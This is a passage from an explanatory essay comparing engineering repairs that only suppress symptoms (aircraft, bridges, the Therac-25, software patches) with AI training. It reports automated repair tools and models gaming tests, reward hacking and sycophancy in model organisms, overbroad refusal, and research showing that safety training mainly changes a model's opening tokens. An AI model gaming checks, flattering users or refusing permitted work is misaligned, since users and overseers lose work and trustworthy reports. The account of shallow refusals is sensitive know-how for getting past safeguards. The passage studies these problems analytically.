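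UPS and Boeing disagree about who should have acted. According to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026), UPS told the NTSB that it had relied on Boeing's assessment. UPS also said that Boeing put the improved inspection in its maintenance manual but never in the federally approved schedule that would have made it mandatory. The company that maintained the aircraft said UPS had asked its mechanics to check only for corrosion.

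The repair of 2008 and 2011 fails most of the checks. Races kept breaking, and the NTSB eventually found ten earlier cases, of which operators had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA. The later change loosened the inspection schedule. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the aircraft had made about 21,000 flights, which is past the old starting point for detailed inspections but well short of the new one. The mechanism was certainly still in use, since UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s after the crash and found broken races on three. The repair does well only on the check for lost behaviour, because a repair that changes so little rarely interferes with anything else.

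In May 2026 the FAA let MD-11s fly again if they had the new bearings and were inspected more often, which combines removal with containment. By then UPS had retired its MD-11s. The physical evidence for the cracking is strong, but the NTSB has yet to state a probable cause or divide the responsibility. The chair of the NTSB (2026) told the hearing that she hoped for a final report by May 2027, and LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15* describes the investigation as continuing on the first anniversary.

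### The Millennium Bridge

The repair to London's Millennium Bridge, by contrast, has held, although researchers still disagree about why the bridge swayed. The footbridge over the Thames opened on 10 June 2000, began to sway sideways under the crowds, and closed two days later. Arup, which had engineered the bridge, measured how people walk on moving platforms in laboratories and then sent groups of walkers across the bridge itself. In one test, the engineers added people to a span a few at a time. The sway stayed small until there were about 160 people, then grew quickly when a few more joined.

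Dallard and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, derived a simple rule from these tests. On average, each walker pushes sideways with a force proportional to the sideways speed of the deck and in the same direction. Damping takes energy out of a moving structure, so the walkers were acting as negative damping. Call the force per unit of speed k, which Arup put at about 300 newtons for every metre per second. Walkers near the ends of a span move less than those in the middle, so N people spread evenly along it contribute kN/2. The structure's own damping contributes 4πζfM, where ζ is the damping ratio, f the frequency of the sway and M the mass that effectively moves. The sway grows once the crowd puts in more energy than the damping removes, which happens at

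**N = 8πζfM / k**

The critical number of people rises in proportion to the damping, so a span that became unstable at 160 people would, with ten times the damping, become unstable at 1,600. Arup fitted 37 viscous dampers, which work like the shock absorbers in a car, and more than 50 weights on springs, which mostly control vertical movement. It then tested the bridge with about 2,000 people. The bridge reopened in February 2002, and the sway has not come back.

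The usual explanation was that a slight sway made people adjust their pace to the deck, so their steps lined up and the sway increased. Strogatz and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, built a mathematical model in which the swaying and the synchrony begin together once the crowd reaches a critical size. Belykh and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, dispute that order of events. They argue that people on a moving deck place their feet slightly differently to keep their balance, and that these corrections feed energy into the sway on average, even if everybody keeps walking at a different pace. Synchrony may follow once the movement is large, but in their models the sway can start without it. They also cite other bridges that swayed without a clear sign of people walking in step.

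The dampers work whichever explanation is right, because Arup sized them from the measured relation between how hard walkers push and how the deck moves, without needing to know why people push that way. The disagreement matters more for future bridges, because a designer who blames synchrony may worry mainly about those that sway at close to walking pace and overlook one that could wobble without synchrony.

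The mechanism is still in use, since people still push and the bridge would presumably sway again if the dampers seized up. But this is good containment. The dampers resemble the brake in the worked example, except that they act on every crowd and the brake acted only in tests. They cost about £5 million and need some maintenance, and the bridge is as useful as before. Answering yes to the fourth check does not rule out a repair if whatever restrains the mechanism works in all the conditions where the mechanism does and somebody maintains it.

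### How a temporary fix becomes visible

Aviation regulators have a public way to say that a repair isn't final. Four days after the Louisville crash, the FAA grounded the MD-11 by emergency directive, and six days after that it extended the order to the DC-10 and MD-10, whose engine mounts are similar. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the FAA said that the cause was still under investigation and, under the heading "Interim Action", that it may make further rules if it identifies a final action.

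Regulators also number these directives and record which ones they replace, so outsiders can follow the history. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Helicopters* (2026), for example, replaced a directive from the previous year about measuring play in a rotor bearing. A replacement may mean that the earlier repair was inadequate or only that the FAA wanted to widen it.

The system covers only hazards that someone has classed as unsafe. Douglas issued its first cargo door changes as service bulletins, and Boeing issued its advice on the bearings as service letters, which rank below bulletins. NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps* notes that the FAA never issued a directive requiring the bearing work. So neither case had a paragraph marked "Interim Action", though both needed one.

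Manufacturers normally get aircraft software approved by following DO-178C, a standard under which they keep links in both directions between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests of that code. Suppose a cockpit warning keeps coming on during one test, and a programmer adds a line that silences it under exactly those conditions. A reviewer can ask which requirement the line serves. If there isn't one, the programmer has to delete the line or propose a requirement to silence the warning, which safety engineers would then read. For the most critical software, the tests must also exercise every decision in the code, so a stray line is hard to miss.

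Traceability can't fix a bad requirement. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software acting on a single faulty sensor in each plane repeatedly pushed the nose down, much as its designers had specified. Traceability links do record why each piece of code exists, so people can challenge that reason.

A developer can link a requirement to a trained model's training examples and test results, but cannot trace a particular weight of 0.8 back to any requirement. Training on failures adds no line of code for a reviewer to question, and an update that silences the warning only in the test looks much like one that repairs the sensor logic.

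Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, proposes "learning assurance" in its *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 and 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). The applicant defines the conditions the model is meant to work in, shows that the data represent them, controls the training process and tests whether the trained model generalises to new data. The guidance concentrates on models whose weights stay fixed in service. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA likewise separates "learned" AI, which is trained beforehand and then frozen, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing during operation. It prefers to start with lower-risk uses and build up experience.

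These proposals would catch some symptom suppression. For example, a model trained only on failures from the test setting, like the one in the worked example, should fail a requirement that the data cover the real operating conditions. But the proposals ask for evidence about the data and the behaviour instead of a reason for every part, so they are more like the checks on new conditions and lost behaviour than an inspection of the mechanism. They also depend heavily on the applicant listing all the operating conditions, and de Havilland's list of suspects shows that such a list can be incomplete.

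### The case against "root cause"

Some of the best-known researchers in accident investigation think it is naive to assume, as we have so far in this comparison, that a failure has a cause for engineers to find.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents come from inadequate control across a whole system, including its managers and regulators as well as its hardware. In her view, much of what engineers call root-cause repair treats symptoms. Investigators who trace a chain of events back to a root cause choose where to stop, and they often stop at a broken part or a person who made a mistake. The organisation fixes that, feels it has regained control, and then has another accident for much the same underlying reasons.

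The Louisville crash fits her argument well. An investigator could name any of several things as the root cause: the groove, Boeing's confidence in the second lug, the letters' failure to mention the cracked lug, the optional inspection, the longer interval or the patchy reporting. Removing the groove should prevent another crash like this one, but it won't keep people from misjudging the importance of other parts.

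Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, treats a cause in *Barriers and Accident Prevention* (2004) as something investigators construct afterwards rather than find. The Comet inquiry illustrates this. The government's lawyers asked the court what had caused the disaster near Elba, and then whether several factors had contributed. The court answered that the cause was fatigue and that the second question did not arise. But the court also heard criticism of the design, the fatigue test and the way the company had dealt with cracks.

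Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. Each manual is based on some model of how accidents happen, which steers investigators towards certain kinds of cause. If a manual covers barriers and procedures, investigators will report failed barriers and ignored procedures. In a second study, *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), they interviewed investigators and found that recommendations also depend on factors such as cost and who has the power to carry them out. For example, the NTSB recommended vents for the DC-10 floor in 1972, but the FAA required a remedy only after 346 people had died.

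These critics are right that the choice of cause is partly a choice of what to repair, which weakens any claim that engineers reliably find *the* root cause. This is less of a problem for the fourth check, which needs only an identified mechanism that can still do harm, even if it isn't the only cause. Whatever else went wrong in 1954, Comet cabins cracked at their openings after far fewer flights than anybody expected, and a tank test could confirm it. The investigators' decision to look there depended on their manual, but the cracking did not.

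AI developers also compare better with engineers under Leveson's argument than they do in the simple comparison. When OpenAI traced the flattery in GPT-4o to the way it had combined its training scores, it was examining the process that produced the fault, which is closer to what she recommends than searching for the circuit responsible. And a researcher who looks inside a model can make the mistake that Lundberg and colleagues describe, by finding the sort of mechanism that the available tools can detect.

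### Why the cases give no failure rate

The first repair failed in three of these four cases, but that proportion does not show how often engineers suppress symptoms. The Comet, the DC-10 and the MD-11 are well documented because people died after a repair, or after a decision that none was urgent, whereas repairs that work do not lead to public inquiries. The cases do establish that engineers sometimes leave a cause in place, whether they have no diagnosis (the Comet), a correct diagnosis (the DC-10) or a diagnosis that identifies the crack but misjudges its consequences (the MD-11).

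Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year, according to Aviation Week's coverage of the Louisville hearing. About half concern potential safety issues, and 50 to 100, at most one report in 40, lead to airworthiness directives. These figures don't show how often repairs succeed, because a report that leads to no directive may describe a harmless fault, a fault that Boeing has properly repaired, or one that people have misjudged, as they did the bearing. Measuring the success rate would require a complete list of repairs and a check on whether each fault came back. Software researchers have come closest to doing this, since a program's version history records the repairs that programmers later had to redo.

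## Software repairs judged by whether the tests pass

Programmers can also repair the wrong part, as de Havilland did with the Comet. A well-known example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). The machine was involved in six known major accidents between 1985 and 1987.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed a beam about a hundred times stronger, because a filter in its path absorbed most of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If it stopped in the wrong position, the patient could receive the beam at close to full strength. Manufacturers traditionally guarded against this with hardware interlocks, which physically keep the beam off unless everything is in place. AECL replaced many of these interlocks with software checks in the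 Therac-25.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL could not reproduce the fault. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the company suspected that one of the microswitches reporting the turntable's position had briefly failed. Its engineers found that a single wrong signal could make the computer misread the turntable's position, and they changed the design to prevent this. AECL told hospitals that the change had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. It also told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm on the exact cause.

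In December a Therac-25 with the new design burned a patient in Yakima, Washington. The repair had made the overdose harder to recognise. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed it was an overdose, because of AECL's modifications and the claimed improvement.

The next two overdoses, in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986, killed both patients. After the first, AECL's engineers spent a day trying to reproduce the fault and then suggested an electrical problem, but an outside firm could not find one. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until he could trigger the fault at will. Leveson and Turner explain that the fault depended on typing speed. The operator had entered "x" for X-ray by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets and checked for edits only at the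 start of that period. If she finished the correction within the eight seconds, the screen showed the new mode, but some of the settings still belonged to the old one.

As a stopgap, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. It then corrected the software. But in January 1987, before it had installed all the planned changes, a different error gave another patient in Yakima an overdose. The program added 1 to a counter each time it ran a set-up routine, and skipped the turntable check whenever the counter was zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to press a button at that moment. AECL repaired this by setting the counter to a fixed non-zero value instead of adding to it.

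An FDA official said that the same error had probably caused the Hamilton overdose, and that the microswitch recall "did not really solve the problem". If he was right, the faulty mechanism had stayed in use for 16 months after a repair that supposedly made the machine 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have based that figure on the failure rate of the switch, which would have left out the software.

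They also object to the idea that correcting each error would have made the machine safe: "There is always another software bug." The FDA required hardware interlocks as well as the software corrections. Hardware protection worked on the Therac-20, a related machine that contained the error behind the Tyler accidents. Its independent circuits kept the beam off, so at one teaching hospital the only symptom was blown fuses when new students practised on it.

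### How often programmers' repairs fail

Samples of ordinary repairs can show how often repairs fail, which the Therac-25 and the aviation cases can't. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sampled repairs to bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8 to 24.4% of the repairs were themselves faulty, depending on the system. The rate was 39% for concurrency bugs, which arise from the timing of processes that run at once, as in the Tyler accidents. In 27% of the faulty repairs, the programmer had never worked on the files before.

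So between one in seven and one in four repairs went wrong, even though the programmers could read every line of the code. The range is a minimum because some faulty repairs had presumably not yet been discovered. It includes repairs that removed the original bug but created another, so it does not estimate how often repairs only suppressed symptoms. The software researcher Capers Jones, quoted in *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), put repairs that create new bugs at roughly 7% of all repairs, and above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes chains of these failures, in which a repair fixes something an earlier change broke but breaks something else.

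### Security patches that attackers get round

Security researchers have better evidence on whether a repair left the cause in place, because attackers look for other ways to reach it. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for security flaws, publishes yearly reviews of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) found that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected that year were closely related to flaws that were already public. For some, the attacker only had to change a line or two of code.

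Stone calls a patch correct if it completely stops attackers from exploiting the flaw, and comprehensive if it does so everywhere the flaw occurs. She writes that software companies often block only the route used in the sample attack they received. Patching this way closely resembles training a model on a narrow set of failures.

One of Stone's examples involves FreeType, a library that programs use to display fonts. A font can contain images, and it stores each image's width as a 32-bit number, which FreeType shortened to 16 bits. This turned a width of 65,537 pixels into 1, so FreeType set aside memory for an image one pixel wide, then wrote the full image into it and overwrote adjacent memory. In 2014, after a researcher reported a different way to cause the same kind of overflow, FreeType's developers added a check that rejected images more than 32,767 pixels wide. But the check came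 after the shortening, so an image 65,537 pixels wide would still pass. Attackers exploited this gap in 2020, and the developers moved the check to before the shortening. Stone points out that putting it there in 2014 would have prevented both attacks.

Microsoft had a similar problem with a Windows printing component that let attackers choose where it copied data in memory. Its first patch replaced the memory addresses in the attacker's message with offsets (distances from a starting point), but an attacker could still use these to choose the destination. The later patch checked that every copy stayed within the memory set aside for the message. Microsoft's patch for one Internet Explorer flaw didn't even stop the sample attack.

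Thorough patches can also introduce new vulnerabilities. Chrome's developers fixed a flaw in how the browser determined the type of a loop variable, but Project Zero found that attackers could still exploit it by changing the step size partway through the loop. A more cautious patch prevented this but created a new vulnerability.

The share of related flaws was higher in later counts. Stone (2022) found that at least 9 of the 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that companies had already patched. Stone (2023), in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, counted 17 variants of previously reported flaws among the 41 zero-days in all of 2022. More than 20% of the 41 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021. The newest review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts 90 zero-days in 2025, but its main findings are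 about the attackers and their targets and do not include a count of variants.

The 41% figure is the share of zero-days that were variants, not the share of patches that failed. Calculating the failure rate would also require counting the patches that held, and there are many more of those. Attackers also study old patches for ideas, which raises the share of variants. And a variant isn't always the fault of a patch. One of the six in 2020 was in Apple's copy of some font code, while the related flaw from years earlier was in Microsoft's copy. Stone identified three flaws exploited in 2020 that their makers had not properly fixed. Still, the counts show that many patches leave in place a mechanism attackers can use, and that the makers often learn of it from the next attack.

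### Programs that search for a repair

The programmers in these cases at least tried to work out what was wrong. Automated program repair largely skips that step, which makes it the closest thing in engineering to training on failures. A well-known tool, GenProg, needs the faulty program, at least one test that the program fails, and some that it passes. It then works as follows:

1. It runs the tests and records which statements the program executes in each. Statements that run only in failing tests become the main suspects.
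2. It makes many altered copies of the program by deleting suspect statements, or by inserting or replacing them with statements from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It runs the tests on each copy, keeps those that pass the most and alters them again.
4. It stops when a copy passes every test, then trims away any changes that weren't needed.

The list of suspects resembles the gradient in training. Both indicate where a change would affect the failure, but neither explains the failure.

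In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi et al., 2015) re-examined the patches and found correct ones for only two bugs. For 37 of the 55 bugs, the patched program did not give the right output on the tests. The test scripts often checked only that the program had finished without reporting an error.

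Most of the patches, including those from two similar tools, amounted to deleting functionality. If a program crashes when it opens a certain kind of file, deleting the code that opens such files will stop the crash. The tests will still pass unless one of them requires such a file to open. Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg, which showed how little the tests required.

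Lehman and colleagues (2018) collected stranger examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. The repaired program output an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, the tests compared the program's output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg's solution deleted the file.

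Smith and colleagues (2015) measured the problem more systematically in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They used small programs written by students, each with two independent sets of tests. The repair tools saw one set, and the researchers used the other to check the patches under new conditions. The patches were unlikely to raise the share of unseen tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most tests, a patch was as likely to break an unseen test as to fix one. The patches were better when the tests the tools saw covered more of the program's behaviour.

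But the students' own repairs also fitted the visible tests too closely, and the tools did no worse. Evidently, people who understand a program well enough to edit it by hand can still repair it only as far as the tests require.

### Patches written by language models

Language models now write much better patches than GenProg did. Developers often measure these models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The benchmark gives the model a description of each problem and the project's code, then runs hidden tests on the model's patch.

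*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compared patches from three leading tools with those written by the projects' own programmers. The benchmark ran only some of each project's tests, so 7.8% of all the patches counted as correct even though they failed the full set. The researchers also generated new tests to look for differences in behaviour between the AI's patches and the human ones. They found differences in 29.6% of the passing patches and, after reading these, judged 28.6% of them to be certainly wrong, or about one in twelve of all passing patches. The others were harmless differences or cases where the description left the right behaviour unclear.

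In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked project maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed the tests. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project, and they would have turned down roughly half of these, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Maintainers also reject working code for poor style, so this figure is not a rate of incorrect repairs. The patches came from AI systems of mid-2024 to late 2025, which, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. Newer systems may do better.

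GenProg's patches and the language models' patches both had to pass tests, but a passing patch was far more likely to be correct if a language model had written it. The benchmarks differ, so the gap is hard to measure, but one likely reason is that the language models propose better candidates. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct patch and rejects 95% of incorrect ones. If 1 candidate in 100 is correct, then on average about 6 will pass, and only 1 of those will be right. If 50 in 100 are correct, between 52 and 53 will pass, and about 95% of those will be right. Even with equally strict tests, then, how strongly a pass indicates a correct patch depends on how many of the candidates are correct to begin with.

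### How far the comparison with training goes

Developers who train on failures similarly keep a change because it scores well. A low loss is much better evidence of a repair if training tends to remove causes than if it tends to suppress failures and leave their causes in place. The same caution applies when developers choose between alignment methods by benchmark score. A model that refuses every request resembling a bad one is like a program from which GenProg has deleted functionality. Both avoid the failure at the expense of wanted behaviour, and both look like successes until somebody tests that behaviour. The worked example is consistent with Smith and colleagues' finding about coverage, since adding failures from outside the test setting removed the tendency completely.

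The comparison is unfair to training in one respect, because gradient descent usually weakens the cause of a failure at least a little, as it did in the worked example. A programmer or a repair tool can add a line that handles one special case and leave the faulty line unchanged.

The comparison also makes training look better than it should, because people can read a patch. Qi and colleagues could see that GenProg's repairs were deletions, and anyone who reads the FreeType code can see that the check comes too late. A reviewer can reject such a patch before it reaches users, and programmers can usually remove it later without disturbing the rest of the program. Nobody can review an update to 180 million weights this way, so researchers have to run experiments on the trained model to find out whether the update removed the cause of a failure or only suppressed the failure.

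## Inspections of trained models: what the update changed

To find out what an update changed, researchers can compare the model's internal computations before and after it. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the basic difficulty that people decide how a model learns but not what it learns. In several of the repairs researchers have inspected, the model still used the faulty mechanism afterward.

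### Circuits and activation patching

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. GPT-2 medium, a small early model, uses lists of 1,024 numbers and has 24 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which work on one token at a time. A neuron compares the token's list, x, with a stored pattern k, called its key. It then adds another stored list v, called its value, in proportion to the match:

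**output of the neurons = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where each m = σ(k·x)**

Here k·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and σ is a function that turns most negative totals into roughly zero. m is the neuron's activation. A neuron whose value v makes insults more likely has that effect only when m is well above zero, so training can prevent the effect either by changing the neuron's key k or value v, or by changing x so that it no longer matches the key.

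A circuit is a small set of such heads or neurons, and researchers use activation patching to test whether it causes a behaviour. Suppose a model correctly answers B to a geography question, but switches to A when the user adds "I believe the answer is A". The researchers run the model without the hint and record the activations of the suspected heads. Then they run it with the hint and overwrite those heads' activations with the recorded ones. If the answer goes back to B, the hint was changing the answer through those heads. They also patch randomly chosen heads for comparison, because overwriting enough of a model might change the answer whichever heads are chosen.

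Patching shows which components a behaviour passes through, but the behaviour may start elsewhere. If a doorbell rings by itself, cutting the wire will stop it even when the fault is in the button.

### How DPO reduced toxic language

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined a repair in GPT-2 medium, which tends to continue some prompts with abuse. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal numbers, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. They then looked for neurons whose values resembled the probe's pattern for toxicity. Several of these neurons made swear words or insults more likely, and subtracting one neuron's value from the model's last layer made its output less toxic.

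Next, the researchers trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Training made tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers but hardly changed the keys and values of the toxic neurons. Together, the tiny changes shifted x away from the toxic neurons' keys, so those neurons became less active. When Lee and colleagues made a few of the toxic neurons easier to activate, the score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original value.

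In the terms of the worked example, DPO had barely changed *a* and had added a brake. Lee and colleagues suspect that the method encourages this. DPO's loss compares the trained model's probabilities with the original model's, which discourages large changes and so protects the model's existing skills. If they are right, training tends to end near the starting weights partly because of how DPO is designed.

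Reduced activation of the toxic neurons explains only a small part of how DPO lowers toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They patched the toxic neurons in each original model with the activations those neurons had after DPO. Toxicity fell only 2.5 to 24% as far as it did under DPO, depending on the model.

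The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half moved the output away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, so the repair was the modest difference between the two effects. Some of these helpful neurons pointed towards toxicity and became less active, while others pointed away from it and became more active. Patching all the helpful neurons together reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, patching lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.278, while DPO lowered it to 0.241.

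Both studies found that the values stored in the neurons barely changed, so Yang and colleagues give no reason to think that DPO removed the mechanism that produces toxic language. But they show that Lee and colleagues had identified only part of that mechanism, a mistake similar to that of an engineer who finds one cracked bolt and stops looking.

### Refusals and the first few words

Safety training may also change only a small part of each answer. According to Yang and colleagues, Qi and others found in 2024 that it mainly changes the first few tokens a model produces. A model that has learned to open with "I'm sorry" will usually go on to refuse, because that is the natural continuation. But if training has changed little beyond the opening, the model can probably still write the rest of a harmful answer, so the repair depends on the model opening with a refusal.

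In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), Liu, Li and Wu of the security company Palo Alto Networks looked for the neurons behind such refusals. They compared each neuron's activation on pairs of similar prompts and calculated whether the neuron pushed towards refusal or compliance. They use the term "opposition circuit" for neurons through which later training holds back a tendency from earlier training. Such a circuit may be a counterpart of the brake in the worked example.

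Researchers found about 50 neurons, 0.014% of the total, that seemed to control refusals. Switching them off changed the format of 80% of the model's answers to 520 harmful requests, but only 3 answers complied, all with disclaimers. The neurons determined how the model phrased a refusal, and something else determined whether it refused. Someone who read only the opening words of the answers might have concluded that these neurons controlled whether the model refused.

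The same study shows how closely wanted and unwanted behaviour can be connected. In a model with 2 billion weights, switching off 20 neurons stopped it from giving in when a user kept pressing a wrong claim. It had previously given in on 11 of 30 test questions. But the change also made the model worse at correcting a false claim the first time it came up.

### Four ways to train a model to ignore hints

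Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested a repair in new conditions and for lost behaviour, then looked inside the repaired models. The fault is the one in the geography example, where a model changes its answer because the user suggests another one without giving a reason. Consistency training tries to fix this by making the model answer the same way with and without the hint. Four research teams had each proposed a version:

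- Answer matching (BCT) is SFT on prompts that contain a hint, with the answers the model gave without the hint as targets.
- Activation matching (ACT) pulls the model's internal numbers on a prompt with a hint towards those of the original model on the same prompt without it.
- Attention matching (AttCT) does something similar for how strongly each attention head attends to each part of the question.
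- Rate matching (RMCT) uses RL to make the model choose the suggested letter about as often with the hint as without it.

Answer matching and rate matching work on the model's outputs, like ordinary training on failures. The other two methods work on its internals, but they also involve no diagnosis, since they pull activations or attention back to normal without identifying which of them carry the hint.

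Gupta and colleagues applied all four to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 2 and 8 billion weights. They used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions each time and always put the hint before the question. The hint was wrong for 974 questions (about 80%) and right for the other 239. They wrote down their predictions before each experiment, which makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. Of the 27 predictions they scored, 14 were correct.

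On Gemma, answer matching and rate matching removed at least three quarters of the errors caused by wrong hints like those in training, and the other two methods removed about half. On Llama, rate matching removed nearly all of these errors and answer matching removed the fewest. A developer who tested only hints like these would have been satisfied, but the models improved less on kinds of hint that were not in the training data, such as a false fact planted in the prompt.

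### Correct hints lost their influence too

A user who says "I believe the answer is B" is sometimes right, so Gupta and colleagues checked whether the repaired models still used correct hints. They took questions that a model got wrong without help and added a hint naming either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Training greatly reduced both rates, by about the same amount. The drop for right hints minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points across the methods.

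The losses on correct hints are unsurprising, because under all four methods a model can minimize the training loss by ignoring every hint. The problem was therefore the objective the developers chose, rather than a failure of training to meet it. With answer matching, the target was the answer the model gave without a hint. For 144 of the 239 correctly hinted questions in the training data, Gemma's own answer disagreed with the hint, so training rewarded it for keeping a wrong answer.

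Hints may be worth using even though they contain no evidence, because a model might recognise a right answer once somebody points to it, and users are presumably right more often than chance. One could still argue for ignoring hints, since a model that can't answer a question without help may be unable to tell good advice from bad. But Gupta and colleagues cite RL work by Wang and others in which half the hints were right and the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. Those models resisted wrong hints and still performed well when the hint was right, so it may be possible to teach a model when to accept a hint, provided that the score rewards it.

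Gupta and colleagues tried to do this by changing the targets for answer matching. In one version, they kept the model's own answer as the target if it was right, used the correct answer if the hint was right and the model was wrong, and otherwise left the question out. Gemma trained on these targets lost less of its ability to use correct hints, but it resisted fewer wrong ones. Much of Gemma's improvement from answer matching did not depend on the failures. Training on the model's own answers to prompts with no hints gave about two thirds of the improvement on hints like those in training, although the same procedure made Llama worse.

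These methods compare the model with itself, so they can't be relied on to correct a fault that is present even without the hint. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known fault). Reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) fell in 111 of 175 comparisons. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell in 43 of 174 and tended to increase.

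### The repair faded when the hint moved

To check new conditions, Gupta and colleagues put the same hints in four places: before the question, just before the answer options, just after the options, and at the end of the prompt.

The repairs mostly worked well when the hint came before the options and much less well when it came after them. With the hint at the end of the prompt, activation matching and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the errors on either model, and Llama trained with answer matching made more errors than it had before the repair. The greater persuasiveness of late hints doesn't fully explain this gap. Among hints that had originally been about equally persuasive in both positions, activation matching on Llama removed 82% of the errors when the hint came before the options and 17% when it came after them.

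Part of the explanation is likely that a language model processes text in order. If the hint comes last, the model has already processed the question and the options before it reaches the hint. A repair that mainly changes how the model processes a question that follows a hint would then have little effect.

Rate matching on Llama depended much less on where the hint appeared, so a narrow repair was not inevitable. With rate matching, Gemma developed a bias toward the letter D, answering D on 54% of the questions without hints. This made the repair seem to hold up there too, because a model that keeps answering D looks unaffected by hints that name another letter. When the researchers corrected for this bias, rate matching removed only 18% of the errors with the hint just after the options and 10% with it at the end.

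Varying the position of the hints during training also helped. Answer matching then also worked for hints at the end of the prompt on both models, as the worked example would suggest. On Llama, however, the repair for hints before the question became half as strong, and it depended no more than before on whether the hint was right.

### The old circuit still carried the errors

Earlier work had identified a circuit that carries hints to the answer. Some of its attention heads attend to the suggested letter from the position where the model gives its answer, and others pass on the hint's effect. The circuit already exists after a model's original training on text, before anyone trains the model to be an assistant.

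Gupta and colleagues took the errors that hints still caused in the repaired models and reset the circuit's heads to their activations without the hint. This corrected 60 to 91% of those errors, a share similar to that in the original models. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. So in every repaired model, most of the remaining errors caused by hints still depended on the same circuit as before the repair.

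On its own, this result shows only that training did not remove the circuit altogether. If training had weakened the circuit by three quarters, the remaining errors would still pass through it and patching would still correct them. Most of the remaining errors also came from kinds of hint that were not in the training data.

The researchers therefore tried to find where the repair was by copying a repaired model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time, and measuring how much of the improvement this reproduced. For activation matching and attention matching, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49 to 73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after the circuit reproduced at most 8%. On Gemma, the heads that locate the hint attended to it about a fifth less than before when these methods had corrected the answer, and at most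 2% less when the hint still worked.

These two methods seem to mostly reduce what reaches the circuit and leave the circuit itself able to work. This would also explain why hints at the end of the prompt remained almost as effective as before. The evidence is less clear for rate matching, because it also changed weights that the copying test did not cover.

Unlike the dampers on the Millennium Bridge, this restraint often failed in new conditions, so the repair was mostly symptom suppression. (After some harmless further training, the models also followed hints more often, but so did the original ones.)

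### How much RL and SFT disturb existing circuits

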